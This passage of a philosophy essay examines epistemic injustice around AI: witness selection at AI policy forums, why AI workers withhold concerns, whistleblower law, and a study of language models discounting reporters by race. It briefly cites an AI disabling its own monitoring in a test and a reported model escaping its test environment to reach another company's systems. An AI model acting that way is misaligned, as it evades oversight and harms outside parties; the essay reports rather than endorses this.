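A hearer who discounts AI warnings because of past false alarms is refusing to listen when he uses those alarms to answer evidence they don't address. Suppose a researcher shows him a test in which an AI system disabled its own monitoring. He could reply that the test was unrealistic or that the behaviour would be easy to prevent, but saying that people have always predicted the end of the world doesn't address the result. If he can't think of anything she could show him that would change his mind, he is no longer using the base rate as a starting point.

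Landau-Taylor sets a stricter standard that still leaves room for a true warning. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits, however prestigious its supporters are, and not to believe it until someone has given a full argument with no critical steps missing. That standard is reasonable for believing that doom is coming, but too strict for taking precautions. The *Challenger* engineers could not prove that the O-rings would fail. They could only give good reasons to think that a cold launch was more dangerous than a warm one, which should have been enough to delay the launch.

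## Who gets asked to testify on AI policy

The *Challenger* engineers at least got to put their case to the people who decided on the launch. Most people with something to say about AI never get that far, because legislators and summit organisers can invite only a limited number of people. If prejudice keeps the organisers from thinking of someone, she suffers what Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. A guest list can also be unfair when nobody is prejudiced, and philosophers have a separate concept for that.

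### Fair shares of knowledge

In her 2007 book, Fricker set aside the unfair distribution of goods such as education and information. She thought it "largely incidental" that these goods had to do with knowledge. David Coady disagreed in *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010). Irzık and Kurtulmuş's *Distributive Epistemic Justice in Science* reports his view that an unjust distribution of knowledge matters in much the same way as an unjust distribution of wealth, and can't be reduced to it. Fricker later conceded the point, according to Aidan McGlynn's *Epistemic Injustice*. She now distinguishes discriminatory epistemic injustice, which includes testimonial injustice, from distributive epistemic injustice, in which someone gets less than a fair share of an epistemic good.

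Irzık and Kurtulmuş give an example from New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Before moving back, residents needed to know whether the flood had left poisons in their neighbourhoods. The US Environmental Protection Agency took about 1,800 samples of soil and sediment, but after a first round across the city it concentrated on a few hotspots. People elsewhere learned less about their own streets, though nobody had disbelieved them. Irzık and Kurtulmuş do not consider unequal shares of knowledge unjust when they result from bad luck, or from a division of labour that benefits everyone.

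Coady later argued that testimonial injustice is itself distributive, because it involves an unfair distribution of credibility. Fricker holds that credibility can't run out, but even if she is right, places at a hearing are limited. A senator can believe all sixteen guests at a two-hour meeting, yet if they share the time equally, each gets seven and a half minutes, including questions.

Places at a hearing can be shared fairly without being shared equally. Mudd and Bobadilla, in *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, discuss a 2015 paper in which Fricker says that all citizens must be able to contribute to shared knowledge at whatever basic level equal citizenship requires. On this view, nobody has a right to testify before the Senate, but everyone should have some way to get evidence to the people who decide, such as a written submission that somebody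 reads. Mudd and Bobadilla object that Fricker focuses too much on contributors, since people are also wronged when they are unfairly left in ignorance. If so, a bad choice of witnesses may wrong the public as well as those left out.

### The guest lists of 2023

Between September and December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" to prepare for legislation. Fortune (2023) put the total at 165 guests. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), about 60% of guests at the first forum were well-known figures from technology companies, such as Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Later forums were more mixed. Of the 108 guests at the first six, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities.

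"Civil society" here covers think tanks and trade unions as well as campaign groups. Unions supplied 13 of the first 127 guests, five of whom came to the single forum on the workforce. Schumer called the first group "balanced and diverse", but Axios (2023) reported that more than 70 artists who use generative AI had written to him because the conversation was mainly among companies.

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, said there would be around 100 attendees, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations". His reason for inviting the companies with the most powerful models was to make sure they faced proper scrutiny.

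Two days before the AI summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told the prime minister that the event had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". They also complained that it focused on remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists several large union confederations among the signatories.

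The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) partly supports them. It has 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 universities and civil society groups, 27 governments and 7 international organisations, but no trade union. It does include critics of AI's present harms, among them the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which had both signed the letter. The complaint about workers is therefore stronger than the complaint about civil society as a whole.

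### Summits, panels and secret terms in 2026

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was far more open. It had 793 public events, and Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* estimates that 50,000 people came, but delegates said some of the best conversations took place at private dinners. According to an analysis in *India AI Impact Summit 2026, Delhi*, government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, and companies and industry associations another 35%.

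The United Nations chose the 40 members of its new scientific panel on AI from over 2,600 applicants. The UN's FAQ says that no more than two members may share a nationality and that all must disclose conflicts of interest. Judging by the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, about two-thirds are academics, seven work mainly for companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and none is a trade unionist. Twelve come from Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, but at least four of them hold their main posts in Europe or North America.

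In July the UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Secretary-General António Guterres said gave every country "a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries. Five civil society coalitions still found that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice and that other participants had few chances to talk to governments directly. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they ask the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas.

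The Dialogue also barred anyone from attending solely in a personal capacity, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. A researcher who had just resigned from an AI company, as Coxon did two months later, could have attended only on behalf of another organisation.

The table compares the settings that have usable figures.

| Setting | What the figures count | Companies | Academics | Civil society | Unions | Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean |
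|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate forums, 2023 | 108 guests at the first six | 41% | 13% | About 36%, including unions | 10% of the first 127 guests | No figure |
| UK summit, 2023 | 120 governments and organisations | 33% | 38%, including civil society | Counted with academics | None | 4 of 27 governments |
| India summit, 2026 | Organisers of sessions | About 35% | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
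| UN panel, 2026 | 40 members | 18% | About two-thirds | Very few | None | 12 of 40 members |

Companies have the smallest share on the UN panel, but the panel only assesses evidence and can't set rules. Outsiders can't make a similar count of company representation for the US government's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August 2026 and had not published it by 10 September.

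A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the framework's text and for documents identifying its "trusted partners". On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). This was despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A government may have good reasons to hide how it tests models for dangerous abilities, but those reasons apply less obviously to its partners' identities.

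### What the counts leave out

Even the published figures show little about whom officials listened to. The British list counts organisations, so a company that sent its chief executive and a university that sent one lecturer each count once. The Indian figures show who organised sessions, not who spoke at them. Nobody published speaking times for the Senate forums, though several people who attended the fourth told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm, spoke for a notable amount of time. At the same forum, Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, ran out of time to discuss how banks' algorithms treat communities of colour.

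A speaker's place on the programme matters too. A Brookings article says future organisers should not relegate civil society to "last-day slots in off-center rooms". The counts also don't show whom organisers ignored and who chose to stay away. Before the India summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether groups that try to hold technology companies to account should take part at all.

Union membership is only a rough guide to who represents affected workers, since many of the people AI affects most have no union. Nationality is a rough guide as well. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) lists the exclusion of the global South from AI governance among the epistemic injustices connected with AI. Inviting a Senegalese professor at Princeton to testify helps to correct that exclusion, but she may know no more than her American colleagues about how AI is changing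 work in Dakar.

### Three standards for one guest list

Organisers could choose witnesses for their expertise, for their exposure to the harm, or to balance positions. The Senate's eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", is a good test of how they chose because Miller names all 17 guests. Seven came from companies or investment firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Four were academics, among them Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One came from the union federation AFL-CIO, and five came from think tanks and non-profits.

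If expertise were the standard, Bengio, Russell and the scientists from Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their places, since they understand how the systems work. So would Rocco Casagrande, whose company studied biological threats. The head of Boston Dynamics, which makes robots, would have a weaker claim. The forum would also have benefited from someone who knew how people and governments respond to danger, such as an investigator of nuclear accidents, or a forecaster with a good record.

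People exposed to a risk have a claim to be heard because they will bear the consequences, and they often know things that experts don't. At the workforce forum, Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United represented people who use hospital algorithms every day and see their errors. Duwayne Brooks also had first-hand evidence when the police ignored him. But nobody has yet lived through an AI catastrophe, and everyone is exposed to the risk of extinction, so this standard would not favour any particular group at the eighth forum. The senators could have given two or three places to citizens chosen by lot, as courts choose jurors. They could also have invited someone from an institution in Africa, Asia or Latin America, since none of the 17 came from one.

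Organisers who invite people based on their exposure to AI will have to turn away some who claim it. *Media, Entertainment and Gaming sectors kept out of India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports that Indian broadcasters and games companies said the summit's organisers had left them out although AI affected them more than most. They may be right, but large companies have other ways to reach a minister, and exposure is a stronger reason to invite people who don't.

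Organizers who want a balanced panel have to decide which skeptics to invite. Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, in thirty seconds or less. Russell told Miller that several people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He was surprised that the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

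Russell is prominent among those warning about AI, and Miller doesn't list everyone's answers, so this is one participant's impression. The pattern could arise because investors talk themselves into thinking AI is safe, or because people who already think so are more willing to invest. Leaving out everyone with a financial interest would have removed much of the skeptical side, along with the scientists from Anthropic and OpenAI. The senators could instead have replaced one or two investors with academics who doubted the danger and owned no part of an AI company.

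Balance also depends on how the organisers divide the positions. Critics of present harms can claim a third of the list if the organisers recognise three positions, but they get no places of their own if the organisers recognise only warners and skeptics. The actual forum included these critics, and one of the most contentious topics was whether very capable AI should be the main worry.

No single standard produces a good list of witnesses. Expertise seems the best guide to who should answer factual questions, and exposure seems the best guide to whose interests those questions should cover. Balance mainly guards against bias in the organisers, who may be more impressed by experts who agree with them. A testimonially just institution would also publish its reasons for choosing each witness, so that outsiders could look for patterns of prejudice.

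### Whether wide inclusion weakens the evidence

Every extra witness takes time from the others. An opinion piece in Deccan Herald argued that Bletchley, "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", had come closer than any other summit to concrete government commitments with real requirements for technology companies. If a summit of a hundred people can reach agreements that one of fifty thousand can't, wider inclusion might leave the public less safe. But this comparison is weak evidence about inclusion, because the summits also differed in their aims and political circumstances.

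Inclusion also doesn't have to lower the standard of expertise. The UN had 65 applicants for each place on its panel, so it could require a high level of knowledge and still limit each nationality to two members. Dilution of expertise is a more serious problem when few people are qualified, or when organisers invite someone for one kind of knowledge and then ask about another. A nurse adds to the evidence when she tells senators how an algorithm fails on her ward, but not when they ask her whether a superintelligence would seek power.

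A balanced witness list can mislead too. If 95 of 100 engineers think a dam is sound and a committee hears one engineer from each side, legislators who know nothing else may conclude that the profession is evenly split. The chair can prevent this by saying how common each view is, or by taking the minority view in writing instead of giving it half the time.

The danger is smaller when specialists really disagree. Bengio and LeCun hold very different views on the chance of doom, so a committee that heard only one of them would get a worse picture of the field than one that heard both. The committee would not need to hear two sides on whether a particular model disabled its monitoring in a test, because it could ask for the records.

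Adding one person from a neglected group doesn't solve much either. The only African witness at a hearing could easily face what Davis calls compulsory representation, with everyone expecting her to speak for a continent. Organisers can reduce that risk by inviting several people who disagree with one another and asking each about the subject they know best.

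## Why people with concerns about AI stay silent

Even a witness invited to testify may not say what she thinks. Suppose an engineer, Lena, believes that her company's next model is dangerous but tells senators only that some challenges remain. The senators haven't disbelieved her, because she never told them her view. Whether they have wronged her depends on why she held back.

### Quieting and smothering

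In 2011 the philosopher Kristie Dotson described two ways an audience can silence a speaker, as Warman explains in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* (2021). In testimonial quieting, the speaker talks but the audience does not recognise her as someone who knows what she is talking about, as when Greenleaf dismisses Marge. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her own testimony to what her audience has shown it can take in.

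Dotson thinks smothering typically occurs when three conditions hold. First, the speaker's testimony is unsafe and risky, meaning that the audience could easily misunderstand it and that the misunderstanding could do harm. Second, the audience has shown her that it is not competent to hear that testimony. Third, this incompetence comes, or seems to come, from what Dotson calls pernicious ignorance.

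Her example is domestic violence in African American communities. Outsiders may treat one man's violence as confirmation of a racist stereotype, so some women who suffer it keep quiet to protect their community, even though their silence harms them.

An audience can be competent without being expert. A layman at a physics lecture may understand very little and still be competent if he realises how much he has missed. Someone who hears about one violent black husband and draws a conclusion about black men in general is not competent, because they have misunderstood without realising it.

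Pernicious ignorance is a predictable gap in someone's knowledge that, in the circumstances, harms another person. Dotson contrasts it with a three-year-old's ignorance of voting in Michigan, in a passage that New Discourses' *Epistemic Violence* quotes while attacking her theory. The child's ignorance is just as predictable but usually harms nobody. Dotson doesn't require the hearer to be at fault for his ignorance, so her definition would include some cases that Fricker would excuse as honest mistakes.

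Warman thinks it is too strict to require that the audience has already shown its incompetence. He discusses patients who don't tell doctors about violence at home. Health workers have disbelieved or blamed many women who did tell them, so a patient may reasonably expect the same from a doctor she has just met. If Warman is right, a hearer may have to earn a speaker's trust because of how other people have treated her.

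### Contracts, careers and tactics

Lena's silence probably isn't smothering in Dotson's full sense. The senators might well misunderstand her, and one who jokes about killer robots has shown that he can't take in the warning. But Dotson was writing about oppressed speakers, and Lena is a well-paid engineer. The senators' ignorance comes mostly from the difficulty of machine learning, not from their place in society. The concept would fit better if a black engineer stopped mentioning a system's racial bias because her colleagues always took it as special pleading.

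Lena may also stay silent because of a contract, because she fears for her career, or because she thinks a moderate statement will make her look respectable. The table shows what her audience can do in each case.

| Reason for silence | What she expects if she speaks | Can the audience cause it? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smothering | A harmful misunderstanding | Yes | Listeners who show they can take it in |
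| Contract | A lawsuit, or the loss of her shares | Only if the audience is her employer | Employers, courts and legislators |
| Fear for her career | Dismissal, or no more job offers | Yes, if it includes people who hire | Mainly employers and legislators, though listeners can protect her identity |
| Tactical moderation | Listeners who take her less seriously | Yes, by listening only to cautious speakers | Lena herself, or listeners who don't penalise bluntness |

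Tactical moderation differs from smothering, though the two are easy to confuse because in both the speaker adjusts her words to her audience. Lena could tell the senators that she fears extinction, and they would understand her, but she thinks they will do more if she asks for better testing. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, describe smothering as a form of paternalism, because the speaker interferes with her listeners' inquiry for their own good without consulting them. That seems to describe the women in Dotson's example poorly, since they are protecting their community, not their audience. It describes Lena better, because she has decided for the senators which of her beliefs they should consider.

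### Secrecy terms and whistleblower law

Contracts can keep people silent. OpenAI's old exit terms, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They complained that sweeping secrecy agreements kept them from telling anyone outside about their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because these protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

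The law has since changed in some places. California's SB 53 protects people who report dangers from AI, but only catastrophic ones, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, which doesn't help an employee who fears something the Act doesn't address.

As of August 2026 the United States had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law, and would stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended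 to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In October three members of the House introduced a separate bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

Sayidali and colleagues show why the wording matters with a real incident from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and told the government. California's threshold might have excluded her too, since a break-in like this could easily cause no deaths and cost far less than $1 billion.

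Better laws would not remove every reason to fear speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating. Colleagues who can't tell which account is true may stay silent out of fear, even if the dismissal wasn't retaliation.

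### Staff who signed and staff who left

Speaking as part of a group is safer than speaking alone. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI, some of them anonymously, signed a letter against the Pentagon's demands on the military use of AI. It quotes their view that the strategy they faced "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

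A much larger group signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July, urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

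akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list when it had 1,134 signers. Nearly a quarter of them (267) were anonymous, although Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed by name. Some may simply have wanted privacy. If others were afraid, their bosses' signatures had not reassured them.

The signers expressed very different opinions in their comments. David Clyde of OpenAI felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option of slowing down. Someone who read only the statement would underestimate Clyde's worry and might overestimate Hadfield's.

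Hadfield's comment shows that someone at a company known for its warnings can express mild doubt in public. A firmer skeptic may find it harder. Suppose Theo works for a charity that funds AI safety research and comes to think the danger is small. If he says so, he may lose his job, and his colleagues may decide that he hasn't understood the arguments. If he leaves without saying so, nobody learns why he left. Someone at an AI company who worries more than her colleagues may instead fear being called an alarmist, and the mockery that followed Coxon's resignation gave her good reason to fear it. It is hard to say how common either experience is, because people usually admit to holding back only after they have started to speak openly.

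David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In October 2026 he resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. He argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

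The launch reports set out the company's position, so readers could not learn from them what their lead writer thought of its culture. Whistleblower law might not have helped Robinson much, even under Grassley's bill, because a broken culture is hard to present as a "substantial and specific" danger.

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026). In it, he admits that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had kept himself from forming a concern, so he wasn't hiding one. He also quotes Coxon's explanation that others kept working because they had accepted that the race would go on, and so thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

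People who leave an AI company can speak more freely, but they can no longer see what is happening inside it. Bengio accepts that company staff have far more information than the public. If the most worried staff follow his advice and leave, fewer people inside will be looking for problems, and those who remain will seem more confident as a group than the original staff did. Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and needs researchers, so he has an interest in persuading company staff to move.

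### What a hearer can infer from silence

When speaking up is risky, a hearer who takes silence for agreement will often be wrong. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and one employee would know. She never raises false alarms, and if she were free to speak she would reveal a real flaw 90% of the time, so her silence would lower his estimate to about 9%. But if a contract or fear reduces her chance of revealing a real flaw to 10%, her silence lowers his estimate only to about 47%.

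The silence of ten employees is much stronger evidence against a flaw than the silence of one only if they decide separately whether to speak. If each would have an independent 10% chance of revealing a flaw, the silence of all ten would lower its probability from 50% to about 26%. If the same contract binds them all, or each is waiting for someone else to go first, their silence may be little more informative than one person's. If skeptics like Theo also keep quiet, agreement among AI safety organisations is weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

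Silence is also poor evidence of secret support. Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees, and akrolsmir's list has 191 signers from Google. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, feared signing it or never heard of it.

One person can sometimes end a long silence. In a group of 100 worried employees, the first might be willing to speak even if nobody else has, the second only once one person has, the third only once two have, and so on. When the first speaks, all the others follow. But if the second employee needed two people to speak before her, the first would remain alone, even though the staff as a whole would be almost exactly as worried. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this reasoning to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical crowd doesn't.

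Something like this may have happened in 2026. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, commented that coordination would become possible once people at all the companies saw that the others also wanted to slow down. Coxon signed it too, six weeks before he resigned. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more about his own departure two weeks earlier. Others had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Within days, senators were negotiating an AI safety bill largely because of the resignation, according to sources cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through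 2026 midterms and beyond*.

People who speak up after others add less evidence than those who took the risk first. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, treats the level of support for the July statement as a hopeful sign in itself. The support shows that many employees were willing to back the statement. But 533 of the signers on akrolsmir's list worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, and some of them may have found it easier to sign than to explain why they hadn't.

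Researchers could estimate how many employees hide serious concerns about safety without exposing any of them. Each employee would toss a coin in private. Those who got heads would answer "yes", and those who got tails would say truthfully whether they had hidden such a concern. Nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from a hidden concern. But if 65% of employees answered "yes", about 50 of those percentage points would come from the coin and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully. Since 15 is 30% of 50, about 30% of all employees would have hidden a concern. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how many people at safety organisations hide doubts about the danger.

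### What hearers owe to people who have not spoken

Warman cites studies finding that most women who suffer domestic violence would not raise it with a doctor themselves, but many would prefer the doctor to ask. Some health organisations therefore recommend routinely asking patients about it. Senators could similarly offer to talk with AI workers in private and ask what they had left out of their public statements. The workers should remain free to refuse. If a contract forbids them to answer, the senators would have to change the law.

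One might object that a duty to people who haven't spoken has no clear limit. Everyone keeps some things to themselves, nobody can question everyone, and a hearer can never be sure that he has asked enough people.

This objection applies to only some of what a hearer might owe. Without spending much time, anyone can avoid treating silence as agreement and avoid ridiculing one speaker in a way that discourages the next from speaking. Seeking people out takes longer, but Maitra's idea that some hearers have special relationships with speakers helps to limit who has to do it. Zara doesn't have to look for Tea Party supporters who have given up writing, but a legislator drafting rules for AI should look for people who know how the systems fail, especially if a secrecy clause or a recent dismissal gives them a reason to keep quiet.

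That still doesn't settle how many employees a senator's office should contact. But the duty to give to charity has no exact limit either, and a rich person who gives nothing may still be at fault. A limit matters more when a particular person says someone has wronged her. Lena has a strong complaint against a senator who mocked the last engineer to testify, and a reasonable one against a committee that gave employees no confidential way to reach it. If she held back only because she thought a moderate statement would work better, she can't blame the senators for not knowing the rest.

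## Language models as hearers

A committee that gave engineers like Lena a confidential way to reach it might get thousands of messages and use a language model to sort them. The model would then do part of a hearer's job. A model "hears" a person when it receives their report as text, which may change its answer a lot, a little or not at all. The same thing happens when a doctor disagrees with a diagnostic system, or when a user tells a chatbot it has made a mistake.

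### What carries over to a machine

Researchers can measure how a model treats speakers without settling whether it believes anything. They ask it the same question with and without a person's report, and measure how much its answer changes. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, found that texts people trust and texts they distrust produce different patterns of activity inside three small models. But a model's stated opinion of a source may not match what it does. *Beyond Belief* (2026) treats credibility as a rating that a model expresses, not as a belief, and reports that low ratings did not reliably stop models from acting on false notices.

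Credibility deficit, credibility excess and calibration apply easily to language models, because applying them only requires comparing the weight a speaker gets with the evidence about her or with her record. Prejudice applies less well, because Fricker's prejudiced hearer resists evidence due to an emotional stake, and nobody knows whether a model has anything like that.

It is also unclear whether a model can wrong anyone. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, draws on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who thinks a hearer wrongs a speaker by failing to meet an obligation, whether or not the speaker suffers. That explains Elspeth's complaint against Cal fairly well, but a model may not be the kind of thing that has obligations. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, look at effects instead. They say that a system that handles a message in Swahili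 worse than the same message in English in effect treats the Swahili speaker as less reliable. A speaker can then lose credibility because of who she is, even if the machine has no attitude towards her, and whether she has a complaint depends on the people behind the machine.

### A game with two urns

In most conversations nobody knows exactly how much a report should count, so a credibility deficit is hard to measure. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a game with an exact answer. One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip from an urn and must work out which urn it came from. A simulated participant, the reporter, draws another chip from the same urn and announces its colour, which the model can't check.

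Let *p* be the share of chips in each urn that have its main colour, and *q* the chance that the reporter tells the truth. A red report can come from a red chip truthfully reported or a blue chip misreported, so its worth as evidence for the red urn is:

worth = log [ (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) ÷ ((1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)) ]

The fraction is the factor from the odds rule, and taking its logarithm gives a worthless report a value of zero. If *p* and *q* are both 80%, the chance of a red report is 68% with the red urn and 32% with the blue one, so a red report moves a hearer from even odds to 68%. Seeing a red chip himself would move him to 80%. If he puts *q* at 50%, the fraction equals 1 and he stays at 50%.

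The models had to estimate how often the reporter told the truth, which was 80% of the time. Arnold and colleagues counted an estimate of exactly 50% as declining to assess the reporter. Declining seems to be a separate choice rather than extreme distrust, because the models hardly ever gave estimates between 50% and 60%.

The researchers deliberately varied only the reporter's description, which they chose at random from 22 and which was unrelated to how often the reporter told the truth. One description was simply "another participant". Four added a trivial detail, such as being left-handed, and nine added a word for race or nationality. The other eight covered every combination of black or white, male or female, and professor or elementary-school pupil. Ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them the same model at low and high reasoning effort, each played 30 sessions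 per description, for a total of 6,600 sessions in English.

### Reports that models set aside

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort had the widest gap, declining to assess black reporters in 46% of sessions and white reporters in 9%. When it did make an assessment, it trusted black reporters slightly more (85% against 81%). The table gives the figures for nine configurations.

| Configuration | Declined, black reporters | Declined, white reporters | Trust when assessed, black | Trust when assessed, white |
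|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, low effort | 34% | 13% | 84% | 81% |
| Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 85% | 81% |
| Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 99% | 100% |
| Terra, high effort | 30% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 93% | 93% |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% | 13% | 79% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Opus 5, low effort | 0% | 0% | 92% | 89% |
| Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 91% | 86% |

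Not all language models ignore black speakers. Terra, OpenAI's larger model, declined white reporters more often than black ones, and Anthropic's Opus 5 never declined anyone. In the tenth configuration, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked 66% of sessions with black reporters and 41% of those with white reporters before the model could answer.

An auditor could easily miss a gap like Luna's. Suppose a model trusts both groups at 0.75 whenever it assesses them, but declines them at Luna's rates. An auditor who drops the declined sessions, as many do, will find no gap. If he counts each of them as 0.5, the average is about 0.64 for black reporters and 0.73 for white ones. That still understates the problem, because a gap of 0.09 looks like mild distrust when the model has declined nearly half of the black reporters' sessions. Higher trust in the sessions a model does assess can also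 hide the declines in the average. Luna at high effort declined a black male professor in 27% of sessions and a white one in 10%, yet both had the same overall average of 0.77.

Arnold and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that discourages models from using race in their judgments. A model can comply by ignoring only the reporter's race, but Luna often ignored the reporter entirely. Like Lackey's male scientists, it avoided misjudging speakers by not judging them. In one session, it wrote that it had ignored a black professor's race, gender and job, and then it gave his report no weight.

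The pattern also depended on particular words. Luna at high effort declined "Indigenous" reporters in 67% of sessions but hardly ever gave identity as the reason. In a Spanish version of the game, OpenAI's models often cited identity when they declined someone called *afrodescendiente* (of African descent), but never when they declined someone called *negro*.

Declining can be reasonable. The most common explanation for declining was that the model had no track record for the reporter. Luna concluded that the report was worthless, as a strict reductionist about testimony might. Opus gave the same explanation but saw no reason to doubt a white participant and put its trust in the report at 90%, as a non-reductionist would. A hearer can defend either policy if he applies it to everyone, but Luna switched between them depending on how the reporter was described.

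### Warnings and track records

Telling the model to be careful made matters worse. When Arnold and colleagues warned Luna, at low effort, that reports "are not always accurate", it declined 72% of black reporters, up from 34%, and 37% of white ones, up from 13%. The gap grew from 21 percentage points to 35, although the warning justified only a little less trust in reporters. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, Luna declined between 63% and 93% of every group, including reporters with no description.

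Keeping score worked better. In a longer version of the game, the same reporter spoke in all twelve rounds. In each round the model scored 1 minus the square of its error, which is the difference between its estimate and the truth (1 for a true report, 0 for a false one). If the reporter is right 80% of the time, an estimate of 80% scores 0.84 per round on average, full trust scores 0.80, and declining always scores 0.75. The model does best by stating its honest estimate.

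Scoring alone did not help most models. When Luna at low effort knew it would be scored but never learned which reports were true, it declined almost everyone and stayed at 50% throughout. When it saw the reporter's chip after each round, its trust in both groups rose from about 51% to 76%, close to the 77% (10/13) that Laplace's rule gives after nine true reports out of eleven. By the last rounds, trust in black and white reporters differed by less than 0.02 in four of the five configurations that played this version. Opus at first trusted the black reporter more, at 90% against 82%, and lowered both figures as it saw the record. Changing the procedure did more than instructing the hearer, as Anderson would expect.

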